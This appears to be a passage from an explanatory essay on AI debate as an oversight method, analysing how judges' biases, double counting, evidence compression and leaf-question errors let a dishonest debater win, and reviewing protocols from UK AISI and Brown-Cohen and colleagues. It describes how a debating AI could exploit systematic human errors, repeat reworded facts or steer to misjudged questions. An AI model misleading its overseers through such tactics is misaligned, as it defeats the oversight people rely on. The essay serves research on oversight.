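Two copies of the same AI system usually know the same things. The honest debater is therefore more likely than a lawyer to know what the other side is hiding. But the debaters also share gaps in their knowledge. Neither can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so having an opponent doesn't help the judge.

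If a lie wins exactly when the honest debater fails to refute it, then p equals r, the probability that the honest debater knows the refutation. Honest play is then the best choice only if r is above one half. At r = 0.4, both debaters do better by defending the false answer, even though an honest opponent could refute it in two out of five debates.

### Is there time to present everything?

Even verified facts can mislead a judge who sees too few of them. Suppose that the true side has ten facts worth 1 point each, while the false side has four worth 2 points each. Each side presents up to the same number of facts, starting with its strongest. A judge with a precision of 1 adds up what they see and takes no account of what is missing:

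| Facts each side may present | Lead of the true side | Chance of a correct verdict (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.88 |

Neither debater lies in any of these debates, but the true answer has an advantage only when each side can present more than eight facts. With a lower limit, the format favours the side that can make its case in a few striking points. This error is systematic, so adding judges of the same kind would make it worse.

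Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, call a reader naive if they take facts at face value and ignore why someone selected them. Longer debates do not always help such readers. In a simulation the paper ran with data on about 1,500 homes, naive readers made better decisions when shown ten well-chosen features than when shown all 43. However, the algorithm that chose those features shared the reader's goals, and debaters do not.

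Milgrom and Roberts's argument also requires the judge to reach the right verdict after seeing all the evidence, and a judge who counts overlapping evidence twice may fail to do so.

### Rivals who want more than to win

Collina and colleagues' result on quantal response relies on a different kind of competition, in which each AI system's objective depends on what the user does and the systems' biases must roughly cancel out. They give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each system's objective favours good treatments but also its sponsor's drugs. Because each drug has only one manufacturer, the average of the systems' objectives matches the doctor's, even though no single system's objective does.

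The main theorem concerns a user who picks actions by the logit rule, with payoffs between 0 and 1. It compares the user with someone who has all the information that the user and the AI systems hold between them. In every equilibrium, the user's expected payoff falls short of that ideal by at most the sum of three amounts:

- 2ε, where ε is the largest gap between the user's aims and the best weighted mix of the systems' aims.
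- An estimation error, which shrinks as the conversations get longer.
- The logarithm of the number of actions, divided by λ.

With two actions, the last amount is at most 0.07 for a user with a precision of 10 and at most 0.35 for one with a precision of 2. Random error is therefore one of three sources of loss, and not necessarily the largest.

The theorem assumes that each system commits in advance to a way of conversing. It also assumes that the user talks to all the systems privately and in parallel, honestly reports how good each action currently looks, and updates beliefs correctly. The user's information and the systems' information must be substitutes, meaning that learning one makes the other less useful. The user is boundedly rational only in how they choose an action and in not being strategic about what they say, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who misreads silence or counts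 evidence twice.

In equilibrium, no system can gain by changing its behaviour, so none can gain by switching to completely open conversation. The proof adds up these facts with the right weights to show that the switch also could not much improve the outcome measured by the mix of all the systems' aims. Since that mix is close to the user's own aims, the user must already be doing nearly as well as with an open adviser.

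Noise helps this proof. The user may form slightly different beliefs depending on which system switches to open conversation. A tiny difference in belief might lead a perfectly rational user to choose a completely different action, but it only slightly changes the choice probabilities of a user who follows the logit rule. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that even a fully strategic user might commit to quantal response.

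The guarantee is far too weak for designing actual conversations, though. The estimation error includes a term that grows rapidly with λ. For a user with a precision of 10 and two actions, reducing that term to 0.1 would take more than 10²² rounds of conversation. Real conversations might do much better than this worst case, but the theorem does not show that they would.

Collina and colleagues obtained a simpler guarantee by having the user evaluate all the advisers and then rely on the best one. The user's payoff is then at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide, and the guarantee doesn't require the information to be substitutes. They simulated this version with one to six advisers, using two invented sets of payoffs and one based on film ratings. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff never fell below the guaranteed level. Adding a second adviser improved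 results significantly in most of the cases they considered. The advisers were sets of numerical preferences, so the simulation does not test whether language models would find these equilibria.

Another experiment tested whether a mix of imperfect systems can come close to one person's aims. A language model was given 100 differently worded instructions to rate films like an average viewer, and the resulting ratings were weighted to match human ratings as closely as possible. The best mix had about 71% less error than the best single version. A simple average did worse than the best single version, so averaging alone did not cancel out the biases.

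None of these guarantees covers two debaters who care only about winning. Each debater's reward for a given verdict is the same whether or not the verdict is true, and so is any weighted mix of their rewards. The judge's payoff, however, is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Even the best mix differs from that payoff by 0.5 in each case, so ε is at least 0.5 and the guarantee allows a loss of 1, which is the judge's entire payoff.

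Collina and colleagues describe earlier work by Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui, who showed that under a technical condition, competition between zero-sum persuaders reveals everything in every equilibrium. The condition can hold only if the decision-maker has a different best action in every possible situation. Debate usually fails this requirement because the same answer is true in many situations.

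A small shared interest in the truth would change the result. Suppose that a fraction t of each debater's payoff depends on whether the verdict is correct, and the rest on winning. Averaging the two payoffs cancels the part that depends on winning, and multiplying the remainder by 1/t makes it match the judge's aims exactly. Collina and colleagues note that their guarantees still hold after such rescaling, but that the approximation errors in the quantal response version grow in proportion to it, so a t of 0.1 makes those errors ten times as large. Developers could create this shared interest by independently checking a random sample of debates and rewarding both debaters when the judge's verdict was right.

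## Judges who weigh evidence wrongly

A judge who has seen and verified all the relevant evidence still has to combine it into a verdict, and people make predictable mistakes in doing so. Some of these mistakes only change how confident the judge is, while others make the wrong side win. One can tell them apart by starting with a judge who combines evidence correctly and distorting one step at a time.

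### Adding up log-odds

Kovařík and Carey's model of independent evidence supplies the correct judge. The strength of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of how many times likelier that evidence would be if one answer were right than if the other were. A fact of strength 1 is about 2.7 times likelier under the answer it supports, and a fact of strength 4 is about 55 times likelier. The judge keeps a running total:

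final log-odds = starting log-odds + strength shown for the true side − strength shown for the false side

A total of 0 means the judge thinks the true answer is 50% likely. A total of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. A negative total means the judge thinks the false answer is more likely.

Because each debater presents its strongest evidence first, the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose a debater trails by 5, its last argument had a strength of 1, and it has three turns left. It can gain at most 3, so it cannot catch up.

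In the model, the pieces of evidence don't overlap, and the judge takes each one at face value without asking why a debater selected it. For now, we also assume that the judge makes no random errors and starts undecided, with log-odds of zero.

### Too much or too little weight on everything

The simplest distortion multiplies the strength of all evidence by the same weight, w. A weight of 1 is correct, and a weight of 0.5 means the judge reacts half as much as the evidence warrants. The economist David Grether developed this approach in 1980, and *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) builds on it.

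If the judge starts out undecided and multiplies the strength of all evidence by the same positive weight w, a true lead of L becomes a perceived lead of wL. Both leads have the same sign, so the same side wins. For a judge who also makes random errors, halving w has the same effect as halving the precision, λ. Underweighting all evidence equally therefore makes the judge noisier but doesn't bias the judge toward either side.

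This works because the judge only has to choose between two answers. In Kovařík and Carey's version, each debater names a probability and does better the closer that probability is to the judge's final belief. In the only equilibrium, both name the probability the judge will end up with. If the evidence justifies 95% and the judge gives it half weight, both debaters should say 81%.

A common weight can also reverse a verdict when the judge has good reason to favour one side from the start. Suppose the true answer is surprising, so a well-informed judge starts at −2, and the evidence for it has a strength of 3. The correct total is 1, but a judge with w = 0.5 reaches −0.5 and picks the false answer. Overweighting can instead move a judge too far from a correct starting view. If the judge rightly starts at 2 and sees misleading evidence of −1.5, the correct total is 0.5, but a judge with w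 = 2 reaches −1 and picks the false answer.

Some people ignore the starting point altogether. In one experiment in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants estimated a hidden number from four noisy readings. The number came from a distribution centred on zero, so the best estimate was the average of the readings moved a fifth of the way towards zero. When the readings were independent, participants typically reported the plain average. In one round, the average reading and the median answer were both −1,168, although the best estimate was about −934. The instructions had explained the distribution in detail, and control questions had checked that participants understood it. A debater who reminds the judge of the starting odds may therefore achieve little.

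### A constant lean

A constant lean is the fixed bias b from the quantal response model, and it changes the winner only if the true side's lead is smaller than b. A wrong starting belief has the same effect. If the judge should start at 50% but gives the true answer only a 20% chance, the lean is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. This judge gets a question right only if the evidence justifies more than 80% confidence in the true answer. Both debaters will therefore defend the false answer on the closer questions and the true answer on the clearer ones.

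This kind of bias weakens debate only gradually, because more evidence can overcome it. If each round adds 0.3 to the true side's lead, the true side moves ahead in the fifth round. But no finite amount of evidence can move a judge who starts out certain.

The judge's lean can also shift during the debate. Suppose the judge gives half weight to any evidence against the side that is currently ahead. The true side has one fact of strength 3, and the false side one of strength 2. If the true side speaks first, the total goes to 3 and then falls to 2. If the false side speaks first, the total goes to −2 and then rises only to −0.5, so the false side wins. If the judge weighed the evidence correctly, the order would make no difference. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), which studies a single persuader, finds that order matters when a receiver misreads individual signals, but not when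 the receiver's only mistake is to treat overlapping signals as independent.

### Compressing strong evidence

The distortions so far treat strong and weak evidence alike. A judge might instead perceive each argument's strength as its square root. If the true side has one argument of strength 4 and the false side has three of strength 1, the true side should win 4 to 3, but it loses 2 to 3. Adding more evidence in the same proportions doesn't help. With two arguments of strength 4 against six of strength 1, the true side should win 8 to 6, but it loses 4 to 6.

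Augenblick and colleagues found a milder version of this compression. They told 500 people online that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, each with a known mix of suits. Participants saw a card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that it came from each one. By varying the mix, the experimenters tested sixteen strengths of evidence from 0.02 to 3. On average, people treated evidence of strength S as if its strength were about 0.88 × S^0.76, which gives:

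| True strength | Justified belief | Perceived strength | Typical belief | Weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 0.05 | 51% | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.15 | 54% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.52 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.88 | 71% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.49 | 82% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.03 | 88% | 0.7 |

People overreacted to evidence that justified less than about 64% confidence and underreacted to stronger evidence. Most earlier experiments had used only strong evidence, so underreaction had looked like the general rule.

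Higher stakes don't seem to remove the pattern. Augenblick and colleagues also examined over 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and over 4 million daily prices of stock index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was distant and news was weak, and too little shortly before the outcome. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows how strong each piece of news was.

If a judge applied the fitted curve to each argument separately, fourteen arguments of strength 0.1 would beat one of strength 3, even though their combined strength is only 1.4. A debater with a weak case would then benefit from filling its turns with small points.

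However, participants also gave three cards shown at once less weight than a single card that justified the same belief. This suggests that people underrate evidence that comes in many pieces, which would hurt the debater with many small points. The three-card questions always came later in the experiment, so practice may explain part of the difference. The study also had no persuader, and cards from one deck are much more alike than arguments in a debate. It therefore remains uncertain whether compression favours the side with more arguments.

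If a judge gives strong arguments too little weight relative to weak ones, the honest debater has two protections. First, the judge's error cannot change the result if the true side's strongest argument beats the false side's strongest, its second strongest beats their second strongest, and so on. Second, the honest debater can divide a strong argument into parts. If the judge counts each argument as the square root of its strength, one argument of strength 4 counts as 2, but four separate steps of strength 1 count as 4, enough to beat a false side whose arguments count as 3. Dividing an argument takes more turns, though, and some evidence, such as a DNA match, is hard to divide.

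### Counting the same fact several times

A judge who weighs each argument correctly can still reach the wrong verdict by counting one fact more than once. Suppose the true side has a fact of strength 2 and the false side has a fact of strength 1. The false side cites the original report, then a newspaper article based on it, then an expert who read the article. A judge who treats the three citations as independent evidence gives the false side 3 and the true side 2.

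Economists call this correlation neglect. In Enke and Zimmermann's main experiment, participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw A's estimate and its average with each of the other three, and they knew how these averages were calculated.

In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. Participants in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Working backwards from these numbers also leads to 7.75, but simply averaging them gives 9.88, because A's high estimate counts too much. On a scale where 0 is the best guess and 1 is the plain average of the four messages, the median participant scored:

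| Version of the task | Median score |
|---|---|
| Independent estimates | 0.05 |
| Overlapping messages | 0.68 |
| Overlapping messages, with triple the payment | 0.65 |
| Only two messages | 0.00 |
| More messages, but no harder arithmetic | 0.25 |
| Overlapping and independent versions shown to the same person | 0.02 |

The last version made the overlap stand out without making the arithmetic easier, and the mistake almost disappeared. Most people could do the calculation but had not noticed that they needed to. They did not improve over ten rounds without feedback.

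We can apply these scores to the debate example by assuming that a judge with a score of χ counts each repetition of a fact at χ times its strength. Three presentations of a fact of strength 1 then count as 1 + 2χ. This total is 2.36 for a judge with a score of 0.68, which beats the true side's total of 2, but only 1.04 for a judge with a score of 0.02, so the true side wins.

### What a lone persuader can do with repetition

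*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) studies a single persuader who sends many signals to a receiver. The receiver knows how reliable each signal is but treats the signals as independent. With enough signals, a persuader who plans around this mistake can make the receiver believe almost anything, whatever the truth is.

In the earlier example, where 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts at 50%, suppose the prosecutor presents one investigation as several independent reports. Each report can be weaker, so the investigation can incriminate more innocent people. Applying Levy and colleagues' formula to this case gives:

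| Reports of the same result | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 76% | 54% |
| 3 | 83% | 47% |
| 10 | 94% | 36% |

A persuader who always wants the same verdict can rely on repetition alone, but one who wants the receiver to be wrong in every case needs a subtler design. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and the persuader succeeds if the receiver becomes at least two-thirds confident of the wrong one. With a single signal, the persuader can succeed at most a third of the time.

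With three signals, the persuader can succeed half the time by making all three right in half of cases and only one right in the other half. Each signal is right two-thirds of the time, as the receiver expects. But when two are wrong, the receiver lets one of them cancel the right signal and believes the other wrong one. With ten signals the persuader can succeed two-thirds of the time, and with more the success rate approaches 100%.

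Levy and colleagues call this a worst case, in which the persuader commits to a plan in advance and faces no rival, and the receiver never suspects that the messages overlap. They contrast it with a similar example in earlier work by Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara, where the receiver started with a wrong belief but the persuader could not fully manipulate them. Double counting is more dangerous than a constant lean because the error grows with the number of messages.

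### Whether a rival can undo it

A rival helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2021) modelled two political campaigns that each want voters to choose a different policy. Each campaign controls half of n messages, and every message comes from an outlet with a known accuracy, a. The campaign has to maintain that accuracy on average, but it can choose when its outlets are right or wrong together. Rational voters learn the truth in equilibrium. Voters with correlation neglect count the messages on each side and choose wrongly with probability 2n(1 − a)² / (n + 2).

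For comparison, a single campaign controlling all n messages would mislead them with probability n(1 − a) / (n + 2), averaged over both possible truths. With 20 messages in total, the error rates are:

| Accuracy of each message | One campaign | Two rival campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 2% |

Competition removes most of the errors when individual messages are reliable, but only a fifth of them when their accuracy is 0.6. In both cases, adding messages makes voters worse at choosing. With competition, voters are still right more than half the time, but this depends on the outlets' need to protect their reputations, which debaters don't have unless the rules create it.

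The campaigns in this model can respond to each other only by sending more messages. Similarly, the honest side in a debate can repeat its facts too. If both sides present every fact three times, the repetition multiplies all the evidence by the same amount, and an undecided judge still picks the right winner.

A limit on turns upsets this balance. A debater now gains more by repeating its best fact than by adding a weaker one, so the side with the best single fact wins. Suppose each side has four turns, the true side has four independent facts of strength 2, and the false side has one fact of strength 3. If the judge counts each fact once, the true side wins 8 to 3. If the judge fails to notice rephrasing, the false side can present its fact four times and win 12 to 8.

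Debaters, unlike the campaigns, can also point out the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann's last condition suggests that this could work well, since drawing attention to the overlap almost eliminated the error. But the experimenters were truthful, and nobody argued back. A dishonest debater could claim that the other side's independent facts share a source. Pointing out overlap helps the honest debater only if the judge can tell a true accusation from a false one, for example by tracing each fact to its origin.

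A rule against repetition would help, but it depends on the same ability. Kovařík and Carey note that software can stop a debater from repeating the same words, but the judge has to recognise the same point when it is reworded.

### Biases that differ between people

So far every judge has had the same bias. Suppose instead that the true side leads by 1 and that judges fall into three equal groups. One group is biased towards the true side by 3, another is biased towards the false side by 3, and the third is unbiased. Two-thirds of judges will pick the true answer.

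If the judge is picked at random and the debaters know only these proportions, p is 0.67. Both debaters do best by giving the true answer, so the winning answer is always true. If they learn who the judge is before choosing their answers, they will both give the false answer to judges who lean toward it. A third of the winning answers are then false, even though the judges and the evidence are the same.

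When debaters cannot tell which judge they face, individual leans therefore act as noise, just as stable differences between people do in the quantal response model. The chance of a correct verdict is then the share of people whose lean towards the false side is smaller than the true side's lead.

The true answer has the advantage if its lead is larger than the median judge's lean towards the false side. In the example, the median lean is zero. If every judge leaned a further 1.5 towards the false side, only a third would pick the true answer, and the debaters would switch to the false one. Selecting judges at random averages out the differences between their leans but does not remove a lean they all share.

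Panels have the same effect. The majority of nine randomly chosen judges is right 86% of the time in the original population but only 14% after the shift. If every member reads the same transcript, a panel does make it harder for debaters to exploit one person's views.

Most people appear to share the measured distortions. Enke and Zimmermann sorted participants into two types. About 17% were close to rational, with an average score of 0.06, and the other 83% had an average score of 0.79. In the earlier example of one fact presented three ways, the first type would count the false side's evidence as 1.12 and side with the true answer, while the second type would count it as 2.58 and side with the false one. For a randomly chosen judge, p would be about 0.17.

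Most of Augenblick and colleagues' participants also showed compression in the same direction, but to different degrees. On the scale of w, people who answered all three questions correctly on a test of careful reasoning overweighted weak evidence by 0.52 less than those who answered none correctly. Each additional round of practice reduced the weight on weak evidence by 0.07. Choosing judges who reason carefully and giving them practice may therefore reduce this bias in a way that adding more judges of the same kind cannot.

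Hiding the judge's identity protects against debaters exploiting that judge's leanings only if nothing else reveals them. A debater might infer a judge's views from the judge's questions, or from the topic if the people who volunteer to judge it tend to think alike. In Levy and colleagues' model of rival campaigns, each side also sends separate messages to its committed supporters, who hear nothing from the other side. These messages push the two groups' average beliefs apart. With many messages of accuracy 0.75, the gap approaches 50 percentage points, while rational voters would show no gap on average. A debate judge at least hears both sides. But if a single AI model judges every debate, its leanings are the same each time, so debaters can exploit them without identifying the judge.

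## Judge errors when a question is broken into smaller ones

Double counting and compression are mistakes in combining evidence, which the judge doesn't have to do in recursive debate. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims, and a rule fixed in advance determines how their answers settle the original claim. The debaters pick one smaller claim to dispute, Alice splits it too, and they continue until they reach a leaf question, which the judge answers. The prime-counting debate worked this way, with addition as the rule.

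UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines the argument a developer would need to show that a debate-trained system is safe. It describes the aim of such protocols as reaching the answer that would result if the whole tree of claims were expanded and people answered every leaf question. Answering them all would take far too much work for a hard question, so a debate follows one path through the tree. But even a debate that always matches the full tree gives false answers if people's mistakes at the leaves make the full tree's answer false.

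A judge who sees only one sub-claim can also miss a fault in how the sub-claims fit together. In one of UK AISI's examples, a debater defines the same term differently in different sub-claims. Each sub-claim is correct on its own, but together they don't support the conclusion. In some protocols, the other debater can expose this by cross-examining separate copies of the opponent that cannot coordinate their answers.

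### Asking many people the same question

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, treats a human answer as the answer of a person picked at random. In one example, Alice, one of two debaters, reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn and writes down every step. One step is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which is a matter of judgment. For each such decision, Alice states the chance that a randomly chosen person would see a flaw. She and the other debater, Bob, then generate a random number that neither can control alone and use it to turn the stated chance into a yes or a no.

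If Bob thinks Alice has misstated a probability, he stops the debate, and many people answer that one question. Suppose Alice said that three-quarters of people would call a study flawed. She wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters, and Bob wins otherwise. An honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the opponent does.

Bob can catch only errors larger than the tolerance, so Alice can shift many answers slightly in her favour. The protocol therefore needs tasks in which small changes to the answers have small effects on the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the size of this effect with a number K. If no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most K times that amount. The average of many yes-or-no answers barely moves when a few of them change, but a task that depends on whether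 the number of yes answers is odd has a very large K, because changing a single answer can change the result.

The number of human answers needed depends on K, not on the length of the task, but it can still be very large. When K is 1, the tolerance is 1/600, and the constants in the proof require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Doubling K quadruples that number. A looser tolerance would require far fewer answers but would let Alice shade each one more.

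Repetition works here because the protocol aims to reproduce the distribution of human answers. If three-quarters of people wrongly believe that a sound study is flawed, Alice wins by predicting their mistake. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as correct by definition. In slides about their protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters who exploit systematic human errors as a problem for future work. In their paper, they ask whether debate could tolerate wrong answers on a limited set of questions, but they don't settle this.

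### Arguments that survive small errors

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out her entire argument. Splitting claims only as the debate reaches them takes less work, but it lets her use an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find. In prover-estimator debate, a later protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns points if she is right, judged against the next round's probabilities or, in the last round, by the human judge.

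Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can only guess which one to dispute, and for nine of the ten Bob's figure is off by just 10 percentage points, so she can expect to earn little.

This rule gives Bob a way to attack true claims. If a claim needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, he can cast a little doubt on each and so cast a lot of doubt on the whole. Alice therefore needs a stable argument. A split has stability ρ if keeping each sub-answer's chance of being wrong at or below ε always keeps the combined answer's chance at or below ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. Lower values of ρ are better.

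For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies say so, and two-thirds do. Errors in a quarter of the favourable studies would erase the majority, so ρ is 4. A claim that is true only if 99 sub-claims are all true has a ρ of 99. An early version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected the definition.

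Alice can lose with a true argument if it is unstable. Bob can still beat false arguments, stable or not, so instability can make the debate miss useful answers but doesn't make false ones more likely to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think requiring stable arguments is reasonable when people supply the answers, because a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right deserves suspicion. Mathematical proofs often have that structure, though, so the researchers suggest leaving them to proof-checking software.

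### Catching a lie without knowing where it is

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into sub-questions and answers each one. If the agreed rule, applied to those answers, doesn't give her original answer, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her sub-answers. If the figure exceeds a limit, ρ, she loses.
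4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-question at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice splits that one.
5. After d rounds of splitting, a person answers the leaf question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Step 3 measures sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which is mathematically equivalent to stability. Bob gives each sub-answer a weight. If reversing a set of sub-answers would change the result, their weights must add up to at least 1. Bob chooses the weights with the smallest total that meets this condition, and that total is the sensitivity. He then picks a sub-question at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's answer is wrong, correcting her wrong sub-answers would change the result, so their weights add up to at least 1. Since all the weights add up to at most ρ, Bob picks a wrong sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

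Li and colleagues illustrate this with a social science paper whose statistical assumption is justified if most published papers support it. Alice says two-thirds do, but most do not. She must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a lie. If she had claimed 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single lie would have been enough to create a false majority, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it. The limit on sensitivity rules out claims that rest on such a narrow majority.

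The same reasoning gives Bob's minimum chance for other majorities. The last column assumes three rounds of splitting with the same majority each time:

| Share of papers Alice counts as support | Chance of picking a lie in one round | Chance of reaching a false leaf answer after three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 75% | 1/3 | 1/27 |
| 67% | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| 60% | 1/6 | 1/216 |
| 51% | 1/51 | 1/132,651 |

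A single run catches a lying Alice with a probability of at least q = ρ^(−d). With 99 sub-questions per split and three rounds (d = 3), the full tree has 970,299 leaves, but if ρ is 4, about 190 runs are enough to catch her with 95% probability.

Honest play is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it works whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice always wins, and an honest Bob follows the same sampling rule against every Alice. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, based on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. For any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her, but each Alice may need a different Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob with several updates for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to his best response. Li and colleagues expect their own protocol to be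 easier to train.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over a set of questions, so Alice may still answer a small fraction of them wrongly. Li and colleagues' guarantee instead holds for each question separately.

They prove that no protocol can do much better while treating human judgment as a black box, even if the checker sees the whole tree and has help from an honest Bob. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaf questions are different, the checker needs at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d human answers to be right with probability 1 − e. For 90% reliability with a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that means at least 52 answers. The proof shows that a checker who asks fewer questions will usually miss some group of leaves whose answers could reverse the result.

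### When the judge gets the leaf question wrong

All these results assume that the person at the leaf is right. An honest Alice then never loses, so a single loss proves that she lied. Now suppose that the judge gets leaf questions wrong with probability η, independently in each run. An honest Alice loses with probability η. A lying Alice reaches a false leaf answer with probability q, where the judge catches her with probability 1 − η. In the remaining runs her leaf answer is true, and she loses only if the judge errs. Her total chance of losing is:

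q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η = η + q(1 − 2η)

The liar loses more often whenever η is below one half, so counting losses over many runs will eventually separate the two. With q at 1/64, the results are:

| Judge's error rate (η) | Honest Alice loses | Lying Alice loses | Runs needed to classify each correctly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.6% | about 190 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.5% | about 800 |
| 10% | 10% | 11.25% | about 6,600 |
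| 30% | 30% | 30.6% | about 59,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

At a 10% error rate, the gap is only 0.0125. It takes about 600 runs for the gap to equal one standard deviation of the random variation, and about eleven times as many for verdicts to be reliable. If developers reward each run separately, this gap is also the whole incentive for honesty, far below the honesty cost of 0.1 in the earlier example. Rewarding Alice for the result of the full series instead makes the incentive much stronger.

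Reducing the noise at the leaf is more efficient. If nine people answer each leaf question and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. About 290 runs are then enough, where Alice fails if she loses two or more. This takes about 2,600 human answers instead of 6,600, and less than a twentieth as many runs.

Zhang and colleagues analyse a similar problem in which a person who makes mistakes checks a claim from one AI system. In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements, such as whether a speaker is free at the listed time. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass. More checks make it harder for a bad schedule to get through, but they give the organiser more chances to reject a good one by mistake.

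Suppose there are ten requirements, and the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a schedule with a conflict. Zhang and colleagues' formulas then give:

| Checks carried out correctly | Passes needed in a row | Guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 29 | 97% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

The last figure assumes that every mistake causes a true claim to be rejected, so a real organiser might do better. Smaller checks can help if people do them more reliably. But Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about the steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

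Systematic errors do more damage than random errors, which only made detection slower when they affected 10% of the leaves. If Alice knows which leaf questions people consistently get wrong, she can build a false argument whose false leaf answers all concern those questions. The judge then agrees with her at every leaf, so she never loses, however many times the debate runs. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, she may need false answers at only 1/64 (1.6%) of the leaves that Bob's sampling rule would reach.

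A dishonest Bob can exploit the same questions. If the judge is always right, Bob gains nothing by ignoring the sampling rule, because an honest Alice wins at every leaf. But if the judge is consistently wrong about some leaves, Bob can steer the debate to one of them and win every time. The sampling probabilities depend only on Alice's answers and the agreed rule, so software could do the sampling instead of Bob. An honest Alice would then lose only when the random path reached one of those leaves. A dishonest Alice could still exploit the judge's errors, because she decides how to split the question.

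### Letting a debater overrule the judge

UK AISI's safety case lists "good human input" among its key assumptions, and the concern is systematic error. The judge is an AI model that simulates people, so people must be right often enough and the model must represent them accurately. Researchers could compare human judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but the results might not carry over to questions without known answers. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. UK AISI expects this assumption to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish, and suggests letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

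Geoffrey Irving worked out a version of this idea in the 2025 UK AISI post on dodging systematic human errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may flag up to that fraction of the questions and replace the human answers with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any ε-fraction of the questions.

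In the majority example, suppose there are 99 equally likely leaf questions and ε is 10%, so Bob may replace nine answers. If people say that 66 papers support the claim, he can reduce the count to 57, and Alice still wins. If only 47 papers support it but people misjudge nine others and count 56, Bob corrects those nine and Alice loses. However, Alice also loses if 55 papers actually support the claim, because Bob can falsely reduce the count to 46.

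The proposal does not specify which questions to count when measuring ε. Researchers could count the questions that people normally face. But debaters may steer towards strange questions that make up a tiny share of these, so people could still make many errors in debates even if they make few in ordinary life. Bob's allowance would also let him replace nearly every answer in such a debate. Researchers could instead count the leaf questions that trained debaters reach. They can identify these from the debaters' behaviour, but would still have to assume that people get few of them wrong. Further training could also change which questions come up.

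There is also a practical problem, since Bob cannot list every question he would reject. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once Bob has seen the question under debate. Whenever the debate reaches a human answer, Cliff decides whether to reject it, and the system then resets him to his saved state. Random test questions show whether he rejects too many. But Cliff has to anticipate the whole debate from the start, and Irving was unsure how to let him make these decisions gradually, because different branches of the tree may lead to the same leaf question.

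In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes produce better answers to compare against, if researchers know which distribution of questions matters. Another option is to raise ε until it starts to prevent useful work and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". It bases ε on what still allows useful work, and the true error rate could be higher.

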